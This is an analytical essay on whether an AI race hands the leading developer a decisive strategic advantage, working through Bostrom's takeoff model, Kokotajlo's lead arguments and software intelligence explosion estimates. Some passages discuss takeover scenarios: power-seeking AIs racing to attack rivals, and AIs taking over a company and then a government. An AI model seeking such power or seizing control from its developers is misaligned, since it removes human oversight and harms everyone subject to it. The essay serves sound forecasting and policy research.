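# Does competition among several AI developers inevitably give the leader a decisive strategic advantage?

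## What would a decisive strategic advantage be, and why might competition produce one?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2014 book about machines that surpass people in intelligence, and it has since become a working premise in much writing on AI policy. Several companies and countries now develop advanced AI separately, and at any time one of them is usually ahead. Some people infer that this lead must grow until the leader could dominate everyone else. Others expect the leader to stay a little ahead, or to lose the lead now and then, as leaders in most industries do.

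The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers advance it mainly by using more compute, meaning more chips and computing time to train and run a model, or through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model with the same chips. The difference matters in a race because a rival can learn a method from a published paper or a new employee, but a rival without chips has to buy or build them. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's methods and technology to others through publication, trade, hiring, imitation or theft.

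There are also two ways to measure a lead. The time lag is how long a follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. A four-month lag means a small capability gap when progress is slow, but it can mean an enormous one when progress is very fast.

### Bostrom's definition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". By this definition, a project that could take over the world but chose not to would still have the advantage.

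A decisive strategic advantage is far more than market leadership. A company can sell the best model, and earn the most from it, without being able to coerce anyone. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) writes that all the copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties would control different copies and use them for their own purposes. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

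Military superiority doesn't guarantee a decisive strategic advantage either. Mateusz, of the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the US was clearly the stronger side but failed to get the political result it wanted. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. But outsiders have little to gain there, and Mateusz is asking about imposing one's will without unacceptable moral harm, so an actor without such scruples would need a smaller lead.

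A singleton is Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A decisive strategic advantage, by contrast, is something one actor has over the others, and either can exist without the other. States could form a singleton by treaty without any of them having such an advantage. The US was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage then, but it did not use its monopoly to found a world government.

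Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, suggests one might believe this because a world of many powers can become a singleton, but an established singleton can suppress any newcomer and so never becomes a world of many powers again. That argument is about the very long run and could be sound even if no AI developer ever gets a decisive lead over its present competitors.

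Some later writers have tightened the definition. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires that an actor be able to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and that it plausibly have the political will to do so. A bioweapon that kills nearly everyone might then count as such an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This definition is useful for judging a particular weapon but less convenient for judging a race, because it mixes how far ahead the leader gets with what sort of actor the leader is, which Bostrom's definition keeps separate.

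### Takeoff against lag

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a race might have a single winner. He starts from takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, which is far beyond human level. He compares the length of this period with the lag between projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

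To see which lags are realistic, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the US and the Soviet Union both wanted badly.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap, as Bostrom gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
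| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six races between the same two rivals are weak evidence, and he calls the figures very approximate. The 36-month lag listed for the fusion bomb also doesn't match the dates in the table. The Soviet Union was first into space and the US was first with the bombs and the missiles, so a lead in one technology did not carry over to the next. The leader's gap to its nearest rival was also much shorter than its gap to the other countries. Britain had a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

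Bostrom suspects that mathematical inventions match AI more closely than bombs and rockets do, since they need no new physical facilities. For example, two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography were published in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers in British intelligence had known them since the early 1970s. The comparison was reasonable in 2014, when he wrote that AI research required only a personal computer. Frontier developers now spend billions on data centres, which makes bombs and rockets look more relevant than they did then.

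Suppose takeoff makes an AI a thousand times more capable, at a steady exponential rate, and the follower goes through the same process four months after the leading project. We can then compare the two projects at the moment the leader finishes.

| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Three months from starting | 1,000 times |
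| One year | Eight months in | 10 times |
| Ten years | Nine years and eight months in | 1.26 times |

The lag is the same in all three rows. In the first, the follower is still at human level when it faces a superintelligence. In the last, the leader is about a quarter more capable, a margin that a somewhat larger budget might offset. The one-year case is the hardest to judge. A tenfold gap is large, but whether it would be decisive depends on what a system ten times as capable can do to its rival, which can't be calculated from the size of the gap.

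Bostrom also thinks takeoff may start slowly and then speed up, which would put the follower further behind than a steady rate would. He compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the distance between them growing once the first passes the top and begins to descend. The top of the hill represents the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project six months ahead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover, and a project four months ahead would finish one month before.

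Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort spent improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. In one illustration, people supply a constant effort c, and R falls as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI, with c set so that the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort to theirs, the rate becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. From the crossover, where the system's effort equals people's, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18.

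If a follower is on the same curve but four months behind, the leader is about 17 percent more capable at the crossover. By the time the leader has made its thousandfold gain, the follower has reached only about six times the crossover level, and the leader is about 170 times as capable. The curve then goes to infinity, which no physical system can do, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration. Under ordinary exponential growth, a fixed lag produces a fixed ratio between leader and follower, however long the race lasts. The ratio grows only if the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it does on this curve, or if the lag gets longer.

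All of this leaves out copying. Bostrom describes diffusion as a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind, but he doubts that it keeps getting stronger as the gap widens. A follower who drops too far back may no longer understand the leader's advances, or may lack the technology they run on. A leader far enough ahead might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. And if AI systems do the research, competitors can't hire away disgruntled employees. He argues that even a follower who watches the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach. Larks, a commenter on Grace's post, found this unconvincing because a government that can see the leader's code could run it. Another commenter replied that the code might be specific to hardware the follower does not have, and compute is harder to copy than methods.

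*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, replaces Bostrom's test with one based on a model of two power-seeking AIs, the first of which attacks as soon as it can. The first AI needs time A to prepare its attack, and the second needs time D to prepare a defence. L is the lag between them, and T is the length of takeoff. The first AI can strike at T + A, and the second is safe from T + L + D. T cancels out, so there is a single winner if A is less than L + D. With a lag of four months and a two-month defence, the leader wins if it can prepare its attack in under six months, however long takeoff lasts.

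Takeoff length drops out of the simple model because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff and treats A and D as given. This does not refute Bostrom, because takeoff speed could still matter through its effect on A. If a fast takeoff leaves the leader with a superintelligence and the follower with nothing comparable, we would expect A to be short. The model's more lasting lesson is that the follower can prevent a decisive advantage without catching up. It only has to be able to survive an attack, and something far short of parity might be enough for that.

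### From possible to inevitable

The claim that AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage is weaker than the claim that it probably will. Mateusz makes a similar distinction between a "theoretical" thesis, that an AI able to give a superpower such an advantage is possible, and a "practical" one, that the US could build it under present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. He doubts the practical thesis but does not dispute the theoretical one. Inevitability is a stronger claim than either. It requires every realistic course of the competition to end with the leader able to dominate, so a single plausible exception refutes it, though one exception would not show that dominance is unlikely. Bostrom's chapter supports the claim that such an advantage is possible and, if takeoff is fast, likely. For takeoffs of middling length, he says either outcome is possible.

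Pimpale expects systems like today's language models to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent. He calls this a slow takeoff and infers that a decisive advantage is less likely. But Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last many years or decades. Most of Pimpale's range falls in Bostrom's middle category, where whether the leader gains a decisive advantage depends on the shape of the takeoff curve and how far competitors lag behind.

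The claim has prominent supporters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One of them, the "dominance doctrine", holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Its supporters reason that AI will take over AI research, so the developer with the best AI will improve it fastest and widen its lead. They expect the leader to then use its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, and to be able to disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. They also assume that the leader will keep control of its AI.

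Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is the best-known advocate. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he states flatly that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He is more cautious about the size of the lead, saying in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that a few months could plausibly be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, has also written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a pitch deck for investors, which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

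Those who disagree do so for different reasons. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that small groups have usually sold or leased their inventions, and larger groups have overtaken them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he finds conceivable but unlikely. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against a similar view, that rivals close behind and coalitions against the leader will always keep it in check. The "replacement doctrine" in Amadori and colleagues' scheme holds that AI will take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail militarily over the rest.

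Their remaining camp, the "extinction doctrine", accepts most of the dominance story but denies that the developer would be the one to benefit. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it makes no difference who wins a race to superintelligence, because everyone dies. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) notes that until recently most discussion assumed a single controlling AI, and contrasts this with a scenario in which many AIs have roughly equal power for a long time.

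People on both sides often switch between different kinds of leader: a company, a country or a bloc of allied countries. Suppose three companies in one country are within weeks of each other and the best foreign company is a year behind. None of the three has much of a lead, but their country may have a large one if its government can direct what they do. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project they think is close to takeoff, so a company would have to be able to defy its own state before it could dominate other states. A bloc of allied countries can pool chips, money and armies, but its members have to agree on how to use them.

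For competition to hand any of these actors a decisive strategic advantage, four things have to be true of it:

1. The lead lasts, or grows, as AI progress speeds up. Automated research might bring this about, and so might revenue and compute, which economists at the research institute RAND have modelled.
2. The lead grows faster than rivals can copy, hire, buy or steal their way back.
3. Better AI converts into enough economic or military power to overcome everyone else, including followers who have prepared only a defence.
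4. Nobody stops the process in time. Rivals might sabotage it, governments might step in, or the leader might slow down out of caution before it has the advantage.

The outcome is inevitable only if none of the four links can fail. The claim that it is likely is easier to defend, but harder than it may seem. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding and the four were independent, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. They are not independent, however. A very fast takeoff would leave rivals little time to copy the leader or prepare a defence, and governments little time to notice, so the links would tend to hold or fail together.

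## Does a lead grow or shrink when progress speeds up?

It can do both at once. A follower can be catching up if we count the months between it and the leader, and falling behind if we compare what their systems can do. When capability doubles at a steady pace, a simple formula connects the two measures:

capability gap = 2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a follower is three months behind. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

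| Time lag | Gap if capability doubles every six months | Gap if capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.41 times | 8 times |
| One month | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| Half a month | 1.06 times | 1.41 times |

Now suppose the doubling time falls from six months to one, and the follower cuts its lag from three months to one. The leader used to be 1.4 times as capable as the follower and is now twice as capable, even though the lag is two months shorter. To keep the ratio at 1.4, the follower would have to cut its lag to half a month, a sixth of the original, because progress is six times faster. The capability gap grows unless the lag shrinks by at least the factor by which progress speeds up.

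On Bostrom's accelerating curve, a fixed lag meant an ever larger gap, but other curves give different results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares growth curves of the form dA/dt = f(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. If f(A) is proportional to the square root of A, capability grows as the square of time, and the leader's relative advantage from a fixed lag shrinks. With a lag of one year, the leader's capability is 4 when the follower's is 1, but eight years later the leader's is 100 and the follower's is 81.

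If f(A) is A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential, though it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose the follower's lag is fixed at the time the leader takes to go from 10 to 100. The follower's capability is then always the square root of the leader's. The leader is at 100 when the follower is at 10, and at 10,000 when the follower is at 100. The essay gives this widening gap as one reason to worry about AI that improves its own successors, because a wider gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But this argument depends on the follower staying a few months behind. If the acceleration also shortens the lag, the gap need not widen.

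The time a follower needs to catch up can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development but keep accumulating chips. The more chips the follower has, the faster it could close the gap if it secretly resumed work. In the paper's example, catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. These numbers are illustrative, but the effect requires only that the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

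### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case that a short lead can be enough for a decisive strategic advantage when progress is fast. Christiano had predicted that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and people often cited him against the idea of a single winner. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted the prediction but argued that it still left at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain such an advantage.

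He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guesses, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of winning a war against the world of 1910. He says he is not a historian, and his evidence is mostly that new warships and aircraft soon made older ones useless.

If 30 years was a decisive lead in the industrial era, three years should be decisive when progress is ten times faster, and just under four months when it is a hundred times faster. Experts disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 20 percent chance that AI improving its own software would compress ten or more years of AI progress into one.

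Kokotajlo then argues that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common in technology and that a one-year lead is normal, especially for very well-funded projects. A leader could keep such a lead by living on funding from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years, without selling anything that rivals could copy. Spies would get some of its secrets, but he expects the rate of leaks to rise only a little, because people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

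No country did the same during the Industrial Revolution, though Kokotajlo says England tried. As he recalls, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. It is much harder to keep technology secret across a whole economy than within a single company.

He also answers the objection that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use every public innovation as well as its own private ones, so it only needs a bigger stock of private innovations than any other single project has, even if all the others together discover far more.

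His own sketch of such a race contains an arithmetic error. The leading project starts a year ahead, and its lead narrows to six months during takeoff. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to equal the 30 years his argument depends on.

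### Hoarded ideas and shared ideas

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in years.

Suppose everyone shares a pool of ideas that grows by 100 a year, and the leader has 300 more that it keeps to itself. Its rivals will need three years to have as many ideas as it has now. Then progress becomes ten times faster, and the shared pool grows by 1,000 a year. The leader's 300 private ideas now give it a lead of only 0.3 years, and it would need 3,000 for a three-year lead.

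Three years at the new speed may still be worth as much as 30 years at the old one, but the leader needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead in either case. It starts with a three-year lead at the old speed, which is only 300 ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

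He illustrates this with two identical cars that drive up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. Both accelerate in the same way from the same point on the ramp. If they go from 10 to 30 metres a second, the distance between them grows from 30 metres to 90, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

Now suppose a strong wind pushes both cars at the same moment and provides most of the acceleration. If the wind alone takes them from 10 to 30 metres a second, they stay 30 metres apart, but the second car goes from three seconds behind to one. In Kokotajlo's version, the wind supplies 90 percent of the first car's acceleration, so the distance between the cars grows slightly while the time between them falls sharply.

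In the first case, every project keeps all its ideas secret. Suppose each project doubles its number of ideas every year and the leader is a year ahead, with 200 ideas to the follower's 100. Four years later, the leader has 3,200 and the follower has 1,600. The lag is still one year and the leader still has twice as many ideas, but the difference has grown from 100 ideas to 1,600.

The wind represents ideas everyone can use. The closer the leader comes to sharing everything, the more the follower's lag shrinks as progress speeds up. The same goes for research tools. If the leader speeds up by using an AI it keeps to itself, the follower has to build a comparable one before it can speed up too, but if the leader sells access, both can speed up on the same day.

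Kokotajlo's model, which he describes in words, can be written as two equations. Let P be the number of shared ideas and H the number of the leader's private ones. The rest of the world shares everything and finds new ideas in proportion to those it already has, so dP/dt = bP. The leader can use both kinds, so dH/dt = a(P + H). If a is smaller than b, the ratio of the leader's ideas to a follower's settles at b/(b − a), regardless of the initial lead. The time by which followers lag settles at a fixed fraction of the shared pool's doubling time.

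| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Leader's ideas relative to a follower's | Lag if the shared pool doubles every 24 months | Lag if the shared pool doubles every 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 times | 3.6 months | 0.36 months |
| 30 percent | 1.43 times | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 24 months | 2.4 months |

When all research becomes ten times faster, every lag in the table falls to a tenth, but the ratio does not change. The ratio depends on how much of the research the leader does itself. It grows without limit only if a is at least as large as b, meaning the leader turns existing ideas into new ones at least as fast as everyone else put together. So the objection Kokotajlo tried to answer in 2019 has some merit. A project can add to its private stock without out-innovating the rest of the world, but in this model its proportional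 lead then stops growing.

The model treats all ideas as equally useful and assumes that only the leader keeps secrets. If other companies also stopped publishing, the shared pool would grow more slowly and the race would look more like the two cars without the wind.

### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a fast enough takeoff, and that such leads are reasonably common today. But he gave up his reason for expecting a leader to keep one. When a commenter suggested that the correction only adjusted the details, he replied that it led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the shrinking lag makes a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. He gave no new probability to replace his original estimate of 30 percent or more.

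He made an exception for a takeoff in which one company does an unusually large part of the work. He guessed that doing 30 percent of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage. If it shared none of its research and everyone else shared everything, then under the two equations it would eventually have 1.43 times as many ideas as any rival.

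Whether 1.43 times is enough to match a 30-year lead in the industrial era depends on how fast useful ideas doubled then. If they doubled every 60 years, a 30-year lead meant having 1.41 times as many as everyone else, and Kokotajlo's guess is about right. If they doubled every 30 years, it meant having twice as many, and the company would need to do half of all the research. He gives no doubling time, so his 30 percent is only an intuition.

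He also explains that he imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by advanced technology, rather than going to war with it. Usually, he imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken over the company itself. Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead of other countries and eventually win a war easily, and thought this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He was more doubtful about smaller actors such as companies. A country can put far more of the world's research behind one project than a company can, so it has a better chance of reaching a high share in the table above.

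In Kokotajlo's later work, short lags again lead to dominance. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he and several co-authors published in 2025, the rivals of a fictional American company start out three to nine months behind it, and China is only a few months behind the US as superintelligence approaches. *AI 2027* still predicts that the leading country will gain a decisive technological and military advantage by default. The fictional company concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, so keeping the best of them to itself would speed up its own progress without speeding up its rivals'. In 2026, according to a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposed that the US and China be highly transparent about their AI research. In his model, this would turn hoarded ideas into shared ones and shorten the lag between the leader and its rivals.

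### Do leaks speed up too?

One commenter on the review suggested that AI research might speed up much more than spying and leaks, which depend on people. Hoarding many ideas would then be easier than it was during earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo replied that he had something like this in mind in 2019. He was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lag, but thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

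*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the related point that human and institutional responses to AI may not speed up along with AI itself. That point is mainly about oversight and policy, so it supports the commenter only indirectly. Some spying could speed up a great deal, though, because AI can do much of the work of hacking into a rival's systems, even if recruiting a human informant takes as long as ever. Kokotajlo acknowledged in his original post that new AI technology might make leaks easier or harder.

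A second part of Gan's model makes it possible to see how much depends on this. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed, faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap closed by diffusion.

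Suppose a leader gains 10 points of capability a month and a follower gains 5 from its own research. The unit is arbitrary, and the numbers only illustrate the formula.

| | Monthly rate of diffusion | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 percent of the gap | 50 points | 5 months |
| Research ten times faster, diffusion unchanged | 10 percent of the gap | 500 points | 5 months |
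| Research and diffusion both ten times faster | 100 percent of the gap | 50 points | Half a month |

If only research speeds up, the lag stays at five months and the gap grows tenfold. If diffusion speeds up just as much, the gap stays the same and the lag falls to half a month. If diffusion speeds up, but by less than research does, the lag shrinks and the gap grows, both by smaller amounts.

In Gan's main scenario, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. That is close to the 90 percent that Kokotajlo's wind supplies, but neither figure is a measurement. Gan derives the 81 percent by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. Better security can slow leaks, but it does little to preserve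 the lead if rivals can get most of the important ideas from published papers or from products they can buy.

### Which kind of lead matters?

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky", because it assumed that dominance depends on time and then that the time required shrinks as progress speeds up. He thought a model based directly on ideas would probably be better. He would have liked data showing that the years needed for a decisive lead had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year, but he had none.

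The 2019 argument still fails if the lead is measured in ideas. The leader's 300 private ideas would not lose value merely because others were discovering things faster, but a decisive lead would still take 3,000. If the proportion matters instead, the leader is worse off. Its 300 private ideas give it 30 percent more than its rivals when the shared pool is 1,000, but only 3 percent more once the pool has grown to 10,000.

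Time could still matter directly if the leader has to prepare an attack before the follower can prepare a defence, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Suppose the lag falls from four months to 0.4 months. If AI also makes both the attack and the defence ten times faster to prepare, the leader is no better or worse off. If preparing the attack means building factories or weapons, it may not speed up nearly as much, in which case the shorter lag helps the follower.

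All of these models also treat capability as a single quantity. The commenter who raised the point about details objected that projects develop many capabilities, and that each may improve quickly until the easy discoveries run out. Different projects would then lead in different fields, and one might have a moderate advantage in many fields or an overwhelming advantage in a single important one. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but suggested that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, the jumps might average out, leaving the overall ability to do it spread fairly evenly. That would make a decisive lead harder to get, unless one capability outweighs the others or, like the ability to do AI research, speeds them up.

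## Can automated AI research let the leader pull away?

The dominance doctrine depends heavily on automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test better AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI could do all the research without setting off an explosion if the difficulty of making discoveries rose fast enough, or if research needed something that AI could not supply.

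Automation might speed up research once, or it might keep making research faster. A one-time speed-up widens the capability gap between the leader and a follower only until the follower automates its own research. Continuing acceleration can keep widening the gap after that.

### When better AI keeps speeding up research

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. Software here means algorithms, training data and the tools that developers build around a model. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use an example to explain when this would happen. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Later doublings take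 more papers because the easy discoveries come first.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last | If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

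The number of researchers doubles each time. Progress slows if the number of papers needed more than doubles, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles. They also count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Once AI does all the research on fixed chips, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

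To see how r affects a race, suppose the first doubling takes 30 days and a follower with the same chips starts 30 days after the leader.

| r | Length of the leader's first five doublings, in days | Leader's software relative to the follower's after the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 2 times |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 10 times |

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1, though the follower would be catching up. With an r of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to recent progress from software and chips combined.

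### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson estimate r from the work of human researchers, relying mainly on the research group Epoch AI, which compared how fast software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, Epoch's median estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in Boolean logic.

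These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as fine-tuning a model after its main training or giving it better tools. They also miss many improvements that give AI new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission might justify doubling r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and researchers in a software-only explosion would not. They put the probability of such an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI has automated all AI research, the stock of chips is fixed and nobody slows the process down. Epoch's estimates are so close to 1 that the adjustments determine whether r is above or below 1, and the adjustments are largely guesswork.

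Forethought later studied how big an explosion would be and estimated r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It expects full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8, and sees about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further. It also gives about a 40 percent chance that three or more years of AI progress would fit into four months. Davidson is an author of both studies, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

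Cunningham and colleagues get a similar return of about 1 with a different method. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, as have the staff and chips that developers devote to research. But other estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 2.5 times for the first stage of training to ten times for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, those estimates would put the return between 0.8 and 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues also count chips as part of research effort, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, more thinking alone would achieve less.

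### Do experiments hold the loop back?

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and running those tests takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 percent to the final training of its models. If experiments are the bottleneck, a thousand extra automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

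Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm cuts the compute needed to train a small model by 90 percent, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments with models of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. With plenty of AI labour, a developer could catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear, and work more on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

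These replies have limits, some of which Eth and Davidson acknowledge. Experiments on small models may reveal little about much larger ones, so researchers may need bigger experiments as AI improves. Past researchers may also have found easy gains at each new scale of computing, and those would run out if the scale stopped rising. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until its owner had more chips. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected more chips, and might have looked for different ones otherwise.

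The benefit of extra thinking depends on how well it can replace experiments. In Forethought's model, research output is proportional to L^α × C^(1 − α), where L is thinking and C is compute for experiments. If α is one half, 100 times as much thinking produces ten times as much research with the same compute. If each idea instead needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra thinking soon stops increasing output. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

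Another obstacle is that training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine tenths as long, the limit would be 20 months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also make the models more capable.

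A leader gains less from having better automated researchers when their thinking is a poor substitute for more chips. In that case, a follower with more chips might do as much useful research with weaker AI.

### Two developers, three months apart

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and both developers progress at the same steady pace. The leader then automates its research and progresses four times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 12 months. If capability used to double every six months, the leader has gone from 1.4 times as capable as the follower to four times.

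Now the follower automates its research and becomes four times faster too. The gap stays at 12 months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in three months. The follower remains three months behind, and the gap grows further only if the speed-up keeps rising.

The table shows the gap in months of former progress. The follower's speed-up takes the same path as the leader's, three months later.

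| Months since the leader automated | Speed-up stays at 4 | Speed-up starts at 4 and doubles every three months | Speed-up starts at 4 and halves every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| 9 | 12 | 48 | 3 |

The gap always equals the progress the leader has made in the past three months. If the speed-up keeps doubling, after nine months the gap equals 48 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader is 256 times as capable as the follower. If the speed-up fades, the gap returns to its original size. Automation could therefore give the leader a large advantage for a few months even without a software intelligence explosion.

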